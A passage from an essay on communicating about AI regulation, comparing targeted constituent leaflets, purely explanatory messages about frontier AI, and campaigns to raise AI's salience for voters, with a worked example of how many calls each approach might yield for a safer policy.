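The same leaflet can't suit everyone. Celeste Maloy already sponsors the bill, so her constituents have no reason to ask her to support it, though they could ask for an earlier start. A resident of Washington, D.C., has a House delegate who can introduce bills but can't vote on their final passage. An engineer at Anthropic has a more important decision to make at work.

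A website could ask for a reader's postcode and show only the options open to her. Some of the method's longer messages already do something similar. In the video trial, for example, researchers pointed the girls to the parts most relevant to them so they didn't have to watch the full hour. But none of the 12 messages was web-based, and someone would have to keep the positions of 435 representatives up to date.

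Readers should learn from the leaflet's opening lines if it offers them no useful option. A reader in Portugal could then stop reading, or turn to a separate message about what her own government can do.

### Explaining AI without a decision

A different kind of message would aim only to help readers understand the issue. It could explain what frontier AI is, how people might lose control of it and who makes decisions about it, without mentioning a bill or a phone number. Such a message would suit readers in Portugal as well as in Ohio, and it would still be useful after the bill had passed or failed. Critics would also find it harder to call the message lobbying.

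The writers would have no easy way to decide what to leave out, and good explanations often don't lead people to agree. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* says that "facts do not determine what to do", because that also depends on people's values. *Testing how different narrative perspectives achieve communication objectives and goals*, a study of science videos, notes that the available evidence doesn't support the idea that information is the key to changing attitudes or decisions.

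That is a problem for someone who hopes that explaining AI will produce support for regulation. But a message meant only to help people understand AI succeeds if they do, and its writers don't need to count phone calls. Still, a reader who finishes it convinced that the danger is real will probably want to know what she can do, which the message won't tell her. The writers could add a one-line link to the decision message.

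### Making AI a higher priority

Campaigners could instead try to make AI matter more to people when they vote, since few of the Americans who want the government to act on AI choose candidates based on the issue. This might influence representatives who read polls even if nobody phones them, and it doesn't depend on whether one bill passes.

The weakness of this approach is that people who care more about AI don't necessarily know what to ask for. Suppose a salience campaign leads 1,000 people to call, and 60% of them ask for the safer policy. That policy then has a lead of 200 calls, 600 to 400. A decision message that led only 300 people to call, 80% of them in favor of the safer policy, would give it a lead of 180. If only 55% of the salience campaign's callers favored the safer policy, the lead from that campaign would drop to 100, and the smaller, better-informed group would do more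 good.

Researchers could estimate these shares by asking people what they would request from their representative, giving them a balanced account of the bill, and asking again. If few people changed their request, a salience campaign would lose little by leaving out the details. If many did, the campaign would be prompting many people to phone their representative and request something they would reject after ten minutes of reading.
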